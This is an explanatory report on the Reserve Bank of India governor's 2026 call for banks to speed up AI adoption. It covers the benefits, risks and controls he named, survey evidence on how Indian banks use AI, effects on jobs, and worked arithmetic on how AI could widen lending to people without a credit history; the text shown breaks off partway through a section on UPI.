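# The Reserve Bank of India's Call for Banks to Speed Up AI Adoption

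## What the governor said at FIBAC 2026

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is India's central bank and supervises the country's lenders. On 11 August 2026 its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, asked bankers in Mumbai to work out where they stood in adopting artificial intelligence (AI) and how they could go faster. He spent about as long on the dangers as on the benefits, then listed five controls he wanted from every institution. Malhotra's *Winning in the AI Era* (2026) is the RBI's text of the address. Reporters in the hall recorded slightly different wording in places.

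Such a speech matters because the RBI regulates much of India's lending. It regulates commercial and cooperative banks, non-bank lenders (companies that lend without a banking licence), credit bureaus and national development lenders, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. Indian officials call these institutions "regulated entities". In his *Inaugural Address* (2025) at the same conference a year earlier, Malhotra said that lenders under the RBI supply about 73 per cent of the credit the real economy needs, and banks alone about 53 per cent.

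Malhotra became the 26th governor in December 2024 for a three-year term, after running the finance ministry's revenue department. His first degree is in computer science and engineering, according to the RBI's *Shri Sanjay Malhotra takes over as RBI Governor* (2024).

FIBAC stands for Financial Institution Benchmarking and Calibration. The Indian Banks' Association and the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry (FICCI) run the conference together every year, according to the Bank for International Settlements' copy of Malhotra's *Inaugural address* (2025). AI was the theme of the whole 2026 event. BCG (2026), the consulting firm that has been a partner in the conference for 16 years, told banks that embracing AI was essential and launched a report at the event with the same title as Malhotra's speech. So some of the governor's enthusiasm reflects the occasion, since he was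 opening a conference about AI.

### The systems AI would run on

Malhotra's case starts from India's existing digital infrastructure. He argued that AI could make financial judgment instant and available to everyone, as the country's payment system had done for transactions.

Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number issued by an authority called UIDAI. UIDAI's *About Your Aadhaar* explains that residents who enrol give a few personal details and their biometrics. About 1.34 billion people hold live numbers, according to Digital India, a government programme. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts. It carries some 24 billion payments a month, Malhotra said in a September speech, *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* (2026).

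An Account Aggregator is a licensed company that passes a customer's financial records between institutions, but only with the customer's consent. A shopkeeper could use one to show a lender statements from an account at another bank. By 31 March 2026 users had linked 284.6 million accounts, about a tenth of those able to share data, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*.

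The Unified Lending Interface (ULI) gives lenders a single connection to records that help them assess loans. State land registries, the tax network, credit bureaus and many others hold these records, and a lender would otherwise have to connect to each of them separately. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub's *Unified Lending Interface (ULI)* describes the data on offer, which include satellite images and the amount of milk a farmer delivers to a dairy cooperative. The Reserve Bank of India counted 117 lenders and 134 data services on the platform at the end of March 2026.

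All of this provides data, but a person or a program still has to judge what six months of milk deliveries imply about a farmer's ability to repay. Malhotra wants AI to do more of that judging.

The AI he described for lending and fraud control is mostly machine learning, which differs from the fixed rules that banks have long used. A person writes each fixed rule, such as one that holds any transfer above 50,000 rupees to a payee the customer added within the past hour. The rule catches what its writer foresaw, but a thief who learns the threshold can send 49,000 rupees. Developers of a machine-learning model supply many past cases, often with known outcomes, instead of writing out the conditions. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as it can make them.

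The output is often a probability. MuleHunter.ai, a tool from the RBI's innovation subsidiary, estimates the probability that each bank account is a mule account, meaning one that receives stolen money and passes it on. The bank then decides what to do about the account. The great advantage of such a model is that developers can retrain it as criminals change their habits. However, nobody can find the reasons for a result by reading the model, as they could with the 50,000-rupee rule.

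### Five reasons to adopt

Malhotra said that the RBI sees AI as a capability to harness and "not merely as a risk to be contained". He gave five reasons why banks could not stay on the sidelines:

1. Credit: models can assess people and firms with no borrowing record from alternative data, such as cash flows, tax filings and utility payments, and each extra loan costs far less to assess. Similar tools can show banks and the RBI financial stress before company accounts do.
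2. Customer service: an employee with an AI assistant can look after more customers, and AI can help with complaints and personal financial guidance.
3. Inclusion: voice systems in Indian languages remove a barrier to banking, and early warning of a default lets a bank counsel the borrower before it has to chase the debt.
4. Efficiency: software can take over much document processing, reconciliation, audit sampling and regulatory reporting.
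5. Fraud: criminals adapt faster than anyone can rewrite fixed rules, so banks need models that spot unusual transactions as they happen.

He was more confident about some of the five claims than others. He said customer service would improve if AI assisted human judgment and did not merely replace it, and that inclusion would improve if banks used AI well. He put no such condition on fraud, calling a rules-based engine "perpetually one step behind" and saying that only machine-learning models could catch anomalies in time. He was nearly as bold about credit, expecting models to reach considerably further than manual assessment ever could.

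Malhotra cited no study, pilot result or cost saving for any of this. That is normal in an opening address, but it means that the case for going faster has to rest on evidence from elsewhere. The one magnitude he offered was the size of the opportunity: a small-business credit market, still underserved, that he put in the tens of lakhs of crore rupees. (A lakh is one hundred thousand and a crore ten million, so this means tens of trillions.)

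### Seven risks

The second half of the speech set out what could go wrong:

1. Opacity: many advanced models do not readily explain their results, yet a small business that a bank turns down, and the regulator, are entitled to know why.
2. Bias and exclusion: a model that learns from past lending can repeat past prejudice against certain places, occupations or communities.
3. Concentration and herding: if many banks rely on a few foundation models (large, general models that many users adapt to their own tasks) or a few suppliers, one error spreads through the system. Similar trading models can also all sell at once.
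4. Vendor dependence: most banks will buy AI from outside, so their contracts need a right to audit, a right to explanation and a workable way out.
5. Data privacy: banks will feel a constant temptation to collect more than they need, keep it too long or use it for purposes the customer never agreed to.
6. Cyber attack: criminals can corrupt a model's training data, or craft a transaction that a fraud detector waves through.
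7. Loss of human judgment: responsibility for a decision stays with the bank, and "the model decided" is no answer to a customer, an auditor or the RBI.

Malhotra called the seventh perhaps the most important. He also said that the RBI watches herding in trading with particular care.

The benefits and risks of AI are hard to separate because they often come from the same mechanism. AI makes judgments at a scale and speed that no workforce could match, which Malhotra called "precisely its promise, and precisely its risk". A prejudiced loan officer harms applicants at one branch, but a model with the same bias harms them wherever it is used, including at every bank that buys it from the same vendor. Banks will also want to hoard the alternative data that let them assess a street trader with no credit record. Criminals gain more from fooling a fraud model as a bank's defences come to depend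 on it.

### Five immediate priorities

Malhotra described the RBI's approach as proportionate, built on principles more than on detailed prescriptions, because a large bank that runs its own models faces different risks from a small bank with an off-the-shelf product. Some expectations, however, would apply to everyone. He asked institutions to treat five things as immediate priorities:

1. Keep a complete inventory of every AI system in use, including those inside vendors' products.
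2. Adopt AI governance policies that the board has approved, with clear accountability for outcomes as well as for purchases.
3. Build the ability to explain AI decisions that materially affect a customer, above all in lending and fraud.
4. Attack and stress-test systems before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
5. Preserve meaningful human oversight wherever an AI error could cause material harm to a customer or to financial stability.

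The other four items depend on the inventory, because a bank cannot explain, test or override a system it does not know it is running. A bank that buys most of its software may well have such systems. Malhotra defined human oversight as people's ability to explain a decision, intervene in it and, where necessary, override it. An employee who only signs off on whatever the model recommends would not meet that definition.

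In return, he promised consultation, a regulatory sandbox where firms can test new uses of AI under supervision, and further work on shared tools to fight fraud.

### How strong the call was

After giving his five reasons, Malhotra called the list illustrative and added, "I do not offer it as a mandate." He said each bank should write its own plan to suit its customers, its appetite for risk and its capacity to govern the AI it deploys. He then urged every bank present to ask itself where it stood and how to accelerate. He said this would take money for infrastructure, staff, training, partnerships and governance, under a deliberate strategy driven by the board rather than a set of disconnected projects.

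Malhotra did call on banks to accelerate AI adoption, and the word "accelerate" appears in the RBI's own text. But he set no deadline, spending target or penalty for slow adopters, and his firmest language was about controls. He urged banks to consider how to speed up, but said that expectations on inventory, testing and oversight "will apply across the board". To meet the expectations he stated, a bank would have to keep all five controls but would not have to adopt AI quickly.

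He made a similar point in closing, saying that the winners will be the banks that best understand what they deploy, answer most clearly for the results and keep their customers' trust, and not necessarily those that adopt the most AI or adopt it fastest. A fast adopter could still win, but he does not treat speed as the measure of success.

Whatever binding force stands behind any of this comes from the RBI's rules and not from the speech.

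News outlets emphasized different parts of the speech. Business Standard's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra urges lenders to accelerate AI spend* (2026), a Bloomberg story, put the push for adoption in its headline but also covered the risks. That evening, the headline of *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026), in the same newspaper's Hindi edition, instead focused on the need for banks to use AI responsibly because they would answer for every decision. *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (Kelkar, 2026), in Business Today, led with the safeguards, as did Free Press Journal's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra Says AI Success For Banks Depends On Accountability*. The news agency IANS (2026) emphasized the prospect of making more Indians "bankable". Each is fair to part of the speech, but a banker who saw only one would have come away with a lopsided idea of it.

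Two outlets went beyond what Malhotra said. Retail Banker International reported him warning that slow adopters risk losing control of the shift. Malhotra contrasted banks that shape their use of AI with intent and banks that let it shape them by default, which a fast adopter can do as easily as a slow one. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* described AI approving applicants whom humans would have turned down. Malhotra did say that models could extend lending beyond the reach of manual assessment, but his argument was about missing records and the cost of each loan. He did not propose that software overrule a loan officer's refusal.

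Some of the variation comes from differences between the speech as delivered and the published text. Outlook Business quoted Malhotra as saying that "AI and AI alone" can limit AI fraud, while in the published text he says that AI can beat it. The difference is small, since he goes on to say in the published text that only machine-learning models can do this.

### Before and after the speech

At FIBAC 2025, Malhotra named three priorities for regulation: financial stability, ease of doing business, and more bank credit at a lower cost of intermediation (roughly, what it costs to turn savers' deposits into loans). He gave AI one sentence, saying that the RBI would keep embracing technology, including AI and machine learning, and expected the institutions it regulates to invest in it too. But he was already telling lenders to adopt technology in general faster, to expand credit and cut costs.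 In 2026 he opened by reporting progress on the three priorities, and the case for AI that followed fits best under the third.

His deputies sounded more guarded in the months between. In September 2025, Deputy Governor M. Rajeshwar Rao called for responsible and measured adoption and said excitement about the benefits should not overshadow risk management, as Panda reported for Business Standard. In April 2026, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. warned that AI without adequate safeguards could amplify existing weaknesses and create new kinds of harm, though he also told the industry not to become defensive, according to Business Today (2026). Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman warned of unprecedented AI-related risks to banks that month.

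AI moved up the agenda at the governor's regular meetings with the heads of large banks. After the December 2025 meeting, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) reported that he wanted greater use of technology to bring down costs, without naming AI. In its account of 14 July 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) said Malhotra had "suggested" that banks use advanced technologies, including AI, to widen their reach, work more efficiently, cut costs and improve customers' experience. He also called for robust cybersecurity, strong internal controls and safeguards against fraud and the misuse of data. The Tribune's headline, *RBI Governor urges banks to harness AI, strengthen cybersecurity and customer service*, used a stronger verb than the official account, and Malhotra himself used "urge" at FIBAC four weeks later.

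At a banking summit in Mumbai a week after FIBAC, Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu repeated Malhotra's calls for an inventory, adversarial testing, explanations and a person with authority to intervene (*A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, Murmu, 2026). He also proposed a stricter test of efficiency than Malhotra had. He argued that if AI lowers a bank's costs but neither reaches new borrowers nor improves customers' experience, the bank has automated the existing system without improving it.

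On 10 September Malhotra addressed financial technology firms at the Global Fintech Festival in Mumbai. He restated the five uses of AI and named six of the seven risks, "among others", leaving out dependence on vendors. He did not repeat the call to accelerate. Malhotra said that AI, quantum computing and tokenisation (issuing assets as digital tokens) were means to an end, and that firms should treat customers' data the way a trustee treats assets held for somebody else. He added that the RBI was still working on a comprehensive AI governance framework for the financial sector, alongside the FREE-AI report that an RBI committee had delivered in 2025 and guidance on model risk that was then in draft.

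He also complained that too much of the industry's effort goes to customers who already have bank accounts, are comfortable with digital services and have credit bureau records, because the returns there justify the cost. At FIBAC, his first reason for adopting AI had been that it could help banks reach everyone else. Cheaper credit assessment makes it possible to lend to them, but a bank can use the same savings to compete harder for the customers it already understands.

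## How Indian banks use AI now and what slows them

In the first half of 2025, about four in five of the institutions the RBI surveyed were neither using AI nor building it, and most of the others ran simple systems. Large banks say they have moved quickly since then, but there is still little evidence that AI has improved their service or cut their costs.

### The RBI's surveys in 2025

The best baseline comes from two surveys in the RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). Between February and May 2025, RBI supervisors sent a short questionnaire to 612 institutions holding nearly 90 per cent of the sector's assets. These included several kinds of bank, non-bank lenders, national development lenders and companies that buy bad loans. The RBI's fintech department sent a longer survey to 76 banks, non-bank lenders and technology companies, then interviewed technology or digital chiefs at 55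 of them.

Of the 612 institutions, 127 (20.8 per cent) were using or developing AI. That percentage gives a tiny cooperative bank the same weight as State Bank of India (SBI), the country's largest lender. None of the smallest class of urban cooperative banks used AI, and adoption was below 10 per cent in the next two classes and 27 per cent among the 171 non-bank lenders. Adoption was much higher among the large public and private banks, so the overall figure understates how likely a typical Indian customer was to encounter AI at the bank.

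However, the RBI defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based systems that do not learn from data. A fixed rule about 50,000-rupee transfers could qualify. The number of institutions running the kind of models Malhotra recommends was therefore probably lower than 127. In interviews, technology chiefs said they preferred simpler models because these were easier to install, worked with old systems and were easier for staff to control and explain.

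The RBI counted 583 AI applications running or in development. Customer support accounted for 15.6 per cent, credit underwriting (deciding whether to lend, and on what terms) for 13.7 per cent, sales and marketing for 11.8 per cent and cybersecurity for 10.6 per cent. Two-thirds of the 76 institutions in the longer survey were exploring generative AI, the technology behind chatbots that write their own answers. Most of these projects were experiments, such as chatbots for employees. The institutions were reluctant to use generative AI in financial services for customers because the data were sensitive and the systems were hard to explain and might be biased.

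Controls lagged behind even this modest level of use. Among the 127 institutions that reported using AI:

| Control | Share with it |
|---|---|
| Retrain models periodically | 37% |
| Test for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% |
| Keep a person involved in the system's decisions | 28% |
| Watch for drift (new data ceasing to resemble the training data) | 21% |
| Keep audit logs | 18% |
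| Use tools that estimate which inputs drove a result | 15% |
| Monitor performance in real time | 14% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since a bank does not need a tool to explain a rule that its own employee wrote. But only 28 per cent of the 127 institutions, or about 36, had human involvement, which is low whatever the technology. Malhotra's request for explanations and meaningful oversight would have been a large change for most of them.

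### Newer figures

BCG, working with FICCI and the Indian Banks' Association, put the share of banks with generative AI uses "under implementation" at 10 per cent in 2024, 44 per cent in 2025 and 86 per cent in 2026. These figures, from the consultancy's report launched at FIBAC 2026, are the best support for the idea of a rush into AI.

A bank could count towards the 86 per cent with a single project that no customer has seen, so the steep rise doesn't show that AI now does much of the work at these banks. BCG itself says banks are experimenting quickly but are a long way from using the technology at scale. The RBI's 20.8 per cent isn't comparable with BCG's figure, because the RBI included hundreds of small lenders and asked about all AI, while BCG asked banks only about generative AI. The two figures therefore don't show that adoption quadrupled in a year.

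Zeta, which sells banking technology, polled 40 senior executives at 18 large banks and non-bank lenders for its 2026 survey. Seven in ten chief data officers said they were actively using AI, and 30 per cent had reached scaled deployment, according to Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026). Only some of the 40 respondents were chief data officers, so these percentages may reflect the answers of only a handful of people. In the survey, banks used AI for tasks that a person can review, such as customer support and document handling, but used it much less for whole workflows and high-consequence decisions.

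In a FICCI and Indian Banks' Association survey of 24 banks in January and February 2026, respondents identified AI as one of the top strategic shifts, according to The Tribune's *FICCI-IBA survey* (2026).

Bank heads differ on how urgent AI adoption is. At a Mumbai conference in October, R. Subramaniakumar, the head of RBL Bank, said the RBI was "very clear" that banks had to move from experimentation to implementation. His statement was firmer than anything in Malhotra's published address. Rajiv Anand, who runs IndusInd Bank, told the same panel that AI adoption was not a race and that banks would progress at different speeds, as Business Standard (2026) reported.

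### What four large banks have deployed

SBI was an early user of conventional AI. It uses models and analytics to disburse personal loans and to monitor transactions for money laundering. Kelkar's *Tech edge* (2026) reported in May that SBI's chairman, C.S. Setty, hoped to have several uses of generative and agentic AI within the financial year. An agentic system carries out a series of steps by itself, such as collecting a borrower's documents, checking them and updating the file. In September, in Business Today's *SBI's AI Vision* (2026), Setty still mainly described what agentic AI could do.

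Bank of India, also state-owned, runs its AI work under the name Project Aditya. In May it had 31 or 32 uses for AI and wanted 50 by the end of the financial year. They cover opening accounts, processing loans, monitoring collections and spotting mule accounts. Bank of Baroda, a third state-owned lender, uses AI in fraud control, underwriting and customer service. It has also introduced a tool that lets a customer and an employee talk to each other in their own languages.

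The bankers Kelkar quoted gave no measured results. Debadatta Chand, the head of Bank of Baroda, said the bank had gained significant value from AI behind the scenes, but gave no figure. A target of 50 uses is easy to track, but it would count a minor internal chatbot the same as a system that halves loan processing time.

Axis Bank, a private lender, opened about 400 branches in the year to March 2026 while its headcount fell 3 per cent and its costs as a share of assets fell by 0.18 percentage points, according to ThePrint's *Axis Bank’s AI Push Signals Slower Hiring Ahead for India Firm* (2026). These figures show that Axis became more efficient, but not how much of the gain came from AI, because they cover the whole bank after years of spending on technology of every kind.

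### Customer service and Indian languages

BCG quantifies Malhotra's claim that an AI assistant lets an employee look after more customers. It estimates that AI could free 25 to 30 per cent of a relationship manager's capacity and raise the revenue each one brings in by 15 to 20 per cent. These are projections based on industry interviews and BCG's own analysis. A convincing test would be to give the assistant to some employees and not to others, then compare the number of customers served and complaints received in each group.

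Subramaniakumar said banks should ask whether each application is ready for customers or should go to employees first. An employee who sees a wrong answer can correct it before it reaches the customer. A chatbot that talks directly to customers saves more labour, but no employee checks its answers first.

Customers' use of AI may put more pressure on banks than the RBI's statements. Sameer Shetty of Axis Bank argued that AI will make it easier to switch banks, so someone might hold savings at one bank and borrow from another (Business Standard, *AI in banking here to stay; banks must gear up for change*, 2026). People stay at mediocre banks largely to avoid filling in forms, which an AI agent could do for them.

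The language claim is the most appealing part of Malhotra's case and among the hardest to assess. In a typical spoken translation system, one model turns the customer's speech into text, another translates the text, and a third may read the translation aloud. Each stage can fail. If the first two each handled 95 per cent of sentences correctly, and their errors were independent, about 90 per cent of sentences would be correct after both stages. A ten-sentence conversation would then have about a one-in-three chance of being free of errors.

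Many of those errors would be trivial, but mistaking fifteen thousand rupees for fifty thousand would not be. In Bank of Baroda's setup, an employee can notice that an amount sounds odd and ask again. A voice system that serves customers without an employee needs another check, such as reading the amount back and waiting for the customer to confirm it before moving any money.

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. For an Indian bank, the average across all customers would be misleading. Suppose nine in ten words came from Hindi speakers, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and the rest from speakers of a smaller language, with a rate of 30 per cent. The average would look acceptable at 7.5 per cent, but the system would be nearly useless to the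 people the language barrier had kept out. Chand gave no error rates, by language or overall, when describing Bank of Baroda's tool.

Language is only one barrier to reaching people without banking services. Institutions told the RBI in 2025 that multilingual chatbots could help them reach these people, but named sparse data, gaps in financial literacy, cost and doubtful returns as bottlenecks. A voice system can explain a loan in someone's own language, but the loan may still not be profitable for the bank.

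### How far AI could lower the cost-to-income ratio

Malhotra said there was scope to reduce banks' cost-to-income ratios. The ratio is a bank's operating expenses, such as salaries, branches and software, divided by its operating income. That income is mostly the interest the bank earns minus the interest it pays, plus fees. At a ratio of 50 per cent, a bank spends 50 rupees on operations for every 100 rupees of income. Losses on bad loans don't count as operating expenses, so a bank that processed loans cheaply but badly could still have a low ratio for a while.

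Indian banks' cost-to-income ratio rose from 47.3 per cent in the year to March 2015 to 48.6 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to BCG. Over those eleven years, operating income grew to 3.1 times its starting level, operating expenses to 3.2 times and technology costs to 6.1 times. The ratio rose even though India became a world leader in digital payments during this period. Anyone predicting that AI will lower it has to explain why AI's effect will differ from that of earlier technology.

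BCG attributes this to earlier software, which handled only structured data and predictable steps. A loan can still require more than 25 documents and 50 fields of manual data entry, and opening an account can involve six to eight layers of manual review. Newer systems can read a scanned bank statement, extract the figures, compare them with the application and send only the mismatches to an employee. This is plausible, but the saving depends on the bank removing some of the old reviews, since otherwise the AI adds another layer.

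BCG estimates that letting AI agents handle most of the lending process would cut operating costs by 40 to 60 per cent. The effect on the whole bank depends on how large those costs are to begin with:

$$\text{new ratio} = 48.6\% \times (1 - w \times s)$$

Here *w* is the share of operating expenses that goes on processing loans and *s* is the fraction of that spending the bank saves. BCG puts credit operations at 20 to 25 per cent of operating expenses for non-bank lenders making small consumer loans. Banks also run deposit accounts, payments and large branch networks, so their share may well be lower. The table includes 10 per cent as an illustration.

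| Loan processing as a share of operating expenses | Ratio after a 40% saving | Ratio after a 60% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.7% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 44.7% | 42.8% |
| 25% | 43.7% | 41.3% |

So a large saving in one process becomes a fall of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points for the whole bank. Even a 2-point fall would more than reverse the rise since 2015.

These figures leave out the cost of the AI. Axis Bank spends about 9 to 10 per cent of its operating expenses on technology, according to NDTV's *Private Banks Cut 13,000 Jobs Despite Opening New Branches. Here's Why*. If AI raised such a bank's technology spending by half, the increase would equal about 5 per cent of operating expenses and cancel most or all of the gain in the top row.

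The ratio is also a poor measure of progress towards the cheaper credit Malhotra wants, because a bank that passes its savings on to borrowers looks less efficient than one that keeps them. With the 20 per cent share and the 40 per cent saving, a bank saves 3.9 rupees for every 100 rupees of income. If it keeps the money, its ratio falls to 44.7 per cent. If it passes the whole saving on through lower interest rates, its income falls too, and the ratio is 46.5 per cent.

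Consultants are more optimistic about returns than the record so far justifies. McKinsey forecasts that banks adopting agentic AI could recover their investment in 10 months and earn 2.9 times their money over three years, according to Free Press Journal's *Banks Could Nearly Triple Their AI Investments In Three Years* (2026). McKinsey also warns about rising costs, security and poorly prepared data. BCG concedes that Indian banks have been investing more but that the productivity payoff "is yet to arrive".

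### What slows banks down

The four obstacles to generative AI that banks ranked highest in BCG's survey were data and infrastructure readiness, a shortage of skills, concerns about regulation and governance, and uncertain returns. These overlap heavily with what Malhotra said banks would have to pay for, but the banks put more weight on data than he did.

Old systems cause part of the data problem. A bank may hold a customer's savings account, home loan and credit card in separate systems installed decades apart, with the same name spelled three ways. A model trained on the raw records may treat them as three people, though an employee could work out that they belong to one. Institutions told the RBI that they struggled to get well-structured data out of their old systems, and most couldn't trace where the data in a model had come from. Without that record, a bank that finds an error in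 one source can't tell which models were trained on it.

The skills shortage goes beyond engineers. Most respondents to the RBI mentioned no effort to teach employees about AI risks, although a few had training programmes with universities or internal centres of expertise. Employees who don't know how a model tends to fail are poorly placed to override it. Only about a third of respondents had any board-level framework for AI, and a quarter had formal processes for dealing with AI failures. More than four in five respondents to the longer survey wanted the RBI to provide a regulatory framework, which suggests that uncertainty about the rules was slowing them down.

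The main obstacle for small lenders is that they have fewer loans over which to spread the cost of AI. If a system costs one crore rupees a year to run, a lender making 10 lakh loans a year pays 10 rupees per loan, while a lender making 10,000 loans pays 1,000 rupees. Smaller institutions told the RBI that they needed low-cost places to experiment safely. Outside the large banks and non-bank lenders, most institutions wanted projects that paid back quickly, and they worried that whatever they bought would soon be obsolete. That worry was reasonable, given how fast models have improved since 2025.

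Banks can spread the fixed cost of AI by buying from vendors or sharing systems, but they then depend on somebody else's model. The RBI governor's encouragement does little for a cooperative bank with too few loans to justify the purchase.

### Jobs

India's ten largest private banks employed 739,452 people in March 2026, 10,114 fewer than a year earlier, according to a count by The Economic Times that the broker Angel One summarized in *India’s Top 10 Private Banks Reduce Workforce by 10,114 in FY26*. The four biggest banks together had 14,364 fewer employees, while five of the others added staff.

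Much of the fall in staff numbers looks like a correction after a hiring spree rather than AI replacing bankers. The same ten banks had added 83,645 people in the year to March 2024, and the two years of decline since then have reversed less than a quarter of that. Rediff's *Automation nudges banks towards leaner workforce* (2026), however, attributed the falls at Axis, HDFC Bank and RBL mainly to long-term investment in technology and digitisation.

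High staff turnover makes such a correction easy because a bank can shrink without dismissing anyone. Kotak Mahindra Bank hired 28,846 people in the year to March 2026 and still ended it with 1,269 fewer staff, so about 30,000 must have left, or some 40 per cent of its workforce. Recruitment executives told NDTV that slower replacement hiring and cost control mattered alongside automation, and one of them, Jayanth Neelakanta of the hiring firm Equip, thought the AI explanation was overstated. According to Kawale and Panda's *Recent decline in headcount not due to AI use*, SBI's deputy managing director, Nitin Chugh, said the bank's staff numbers had fallen because hiring had not kept up with retirements.

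The mix of jobs is a better indicator of technology's effect. HDFC Bank's non-supervisory staff fell by close to 5 per cent in the year to March 2026, while its supervisory staff grew by 11 per cent, according to ThePrint's *India’s banks show how AI is impacting jobs* (2026). This fits with software taking over routine processing, but ordinary digitisation would produce the same pattern even without AI.

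Bank executives disagree widely about how far AI will replace staff. Amitabh Chaudhry, the head of Axis Bank, hopes to grow without adding staff as quickly as before and said, "I don't think any employees will be let go," apart from underperformers. Ramesh Lakshminarayanan, HDFC Bank's technology chief, told the October conference that an AI bank with something like 200 employees instead of 200,000 was coming in two years, or perhaps five. HDFC Bank has about 211,000 employees. At the same event, Rajesh Prasad, a director of Punjab National Bank, expected a human to keep overseeing the AI agents.

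The All India Bank Officers' Confederation, a union body representing more than 325,000 officers, responded to the FREE-AI report by asking for no forced redundancies, a funded national retraining programme and a pause on high-risk uses until safeguards are working, according to The Wire's *AIBOC Cautions Against Unilateral Roll Out of Artificial Intelligence Framework in Banking*. It said it was not against technology but objected to the RBI adopting a framework without consulting unions and consumer groups.

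The confederation also raised a problem with human oversight that Malhotra did not address. The union fears that if banks cannot blame the model for a decision, they will blame the officer instead. It wants protection for employees who follow approved procedures when a model turns out to be wrong. The fear is reasonable, because an officer who expects to be punished for wrongly overriding a model, but not for agreeing with it, will seldom override it.

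## Lending to people without a credit history

Malhotra's first reason for adopting AI was that it could make more Indians "bankable". Indian research supports part of that claim. Payment records help lenders predict who will repay, and lending grew faster in places where people could take up digital payments early. But the predictions improve only modestly, and the studies mostly measure the value of new data rather than AI. Much of the expansion in lending would come from making each assessment cheaper, which also makes it profitable to lend to people who default more often.

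### The size of the gap

About 840 million Indian adults, or 82 per cent, had no formal credit or too little of it in 2022. *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) cites this estimate from the credit bureau TransUnion. AI could help fewer people than that, since many of these adults don't want a loan and others couldn't repay one.

The official figure for small firms is less precise. Malhotra's "tens of lakhs of crore rupees" could mean the whole market or only the unmet part, and he didn't say how much of the demand comes from firms that a careful lender would approve. Even so, lenders would have a great many decisions to make. At an average of 2 lakh rupees per loan, lending 10 lakh crore rupees would take 5 crore (50 million) loans.

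Lenders may have been moving away from first-time borrowers. Ashok Hariharan, the founder of IDfy, said in an interview with Mohan for Business Standard that new-to-credit borrowers received less than 18 per cent of new loans in 2024, down from 25 per cent the year before, and around 10 per cent of unsecured loans. IDfy sells lenders tools for checking new customers, so Hariharan has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

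### From consent to repayment

Suppose a tailor who takes UPI payments and has never borrowed applies for a loan of 20,000 rupees on her phone. The lender asks for a year of her bank statements through an Account Aggregator, and she approves. The lender then receives a list of her transactions with dates, amounts and often the names of the people she paid or who paid her.

The lender's software condenses this list into features, which are numbers that might bear on repayment. *Beyond the Bureau* (Rishabh, 2024), a study of loans to Indian shopkeepers, used 12 features from payment records, including total sales, sales growth, transactions per day and day-to-day variation in sales. Higher sales and faster sales growth were associated with fewer missed repayments, while very steady and very erratic sales were both associated with higher risk. A machine-learning model can learn this kind of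 U-shaped relationship from past cases.

The model uses the tailor's features to estimate her probability of default, say 9 per cent. The lender approves applicants whose probability is below a cut-off, and may charge her more than someone at 3 per cent.

Over the next few months the lender records whether she repays and reports the result to a credit bureau, so she is no longer new to credit. It also adds her loan to the cases it will use to retrain the model. But it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects every tailor, the lender will have no repayment data from tailors to reveal the mistake. A lender can reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting any losses as the cost of finding out whether they repay.

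### Cheaper assessment and better prediction

Suppose the tailor's loan earns the lender 2,000 rupees if she repays and loses it 12,000 if she defaults. Assessing her costs *c* rupees. If *p* is her probability of default, the lender's expected profit is:

$$2{,}000(1-p) - 12{,}000p - c = 2{,}000 - 14{,}000p - c$$

The lender breaks even when this equals zero, at a default rate of:

$$p^* = \frac{2{,}000 - c}{14{,}000}$$

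The break-even rate is 7.1 per cent if an employee has to visit the tailor's shop and check her papers at a cost of 1,000 rupees, and 13.6 per cent if software does the job for 100 rupees. At 9 per cent, switching to software therefore makes the tailor a profitable customer, even if the software predicts no better than the employee.

So cheaper assessment expands credit by letting the lender accept a higher risk of default. Borrowers at the new limit default almost twice as often as those at the old one. The borrowers who repay cover the lender's losses, but everyone who defaults still has a debt and a damaged credit record.

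Better prediction works differently. Take 100 applicants of whom 15 will default, and suppose that at first nobody can tell which. A model then sorts them into a safer half, with 4 future defaulters, and a riskier half, with 11. The lender has to pay for assessing all 100, including those it turns down. Its total profit or loss would be:

| | Assessment costs 1,000 rupees each | Assessment costs 100 rupees each |
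|---|---|---|
| Lend to all 100 | −110,000 rupees | −20,000 rupees |
| Lend to the safer 50 | −56,000 rupees | +34,000 rupees |

The lender needs both improvements to make money on this group, and with both, 50 people get a loan. If assessment is cheap but the lender can't sort applicants by risk, it loses money on the riskier half. If it can sort them but assessment is expensive, it spends too much examining people it then refuses.

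Part of the fall in costs came from electronic identity checks rather than AI. *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality* (Alok and Ghosh, 2026), a working paper for the prime minister's economic advisory council, cites figures showing that opening an account for a customer used to cost between 15 and 23 US dollars, when staff checked paper documents. Aadhaar's electronic identity check cut that to between 15 and 50 cents. Identity checks are only one part of making a loan, and the work left for AI is mainly reading and judging financial records.

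A lender can also reach riskier people by charging more, though higher charges make loans harder to repay. If the tailor's loan earned 3,000 rupees instead of 2,000, the break-even rate with cheap assessment would rise to 19.3 per cent. Alok and Ghosh put Indian microfinance rates at 18 to 26 per cent a year and report that small, short loans can cost more than 36 per cent.

### How UPI changed lending

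UPI gave millions of people a record of income and spending that they could show to a lender. To test whether lending grew as a result, Alok and colleagues compared postal areas where banks that joined UPI early held a large share of deposits with nearby areas where those banks held a small share. People in the first group of areas could start using UPI sooner, for reasons that had little to do with their own finances. They used credit bureau data on consumer loans from October 2015 to January 2019. Lending in the two groups had followed similar trends before UPI launched in November 2016.

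After the launch, lending grew more in the early areas. The extra growth, as a percentage of average lending before the launch, was:

| Borrowers | Number of loans | Value of loans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 55% |
| Prime (good credit scores) | 87% | 74% |
| Subprime (poor credit scores) | 55% | 47% |
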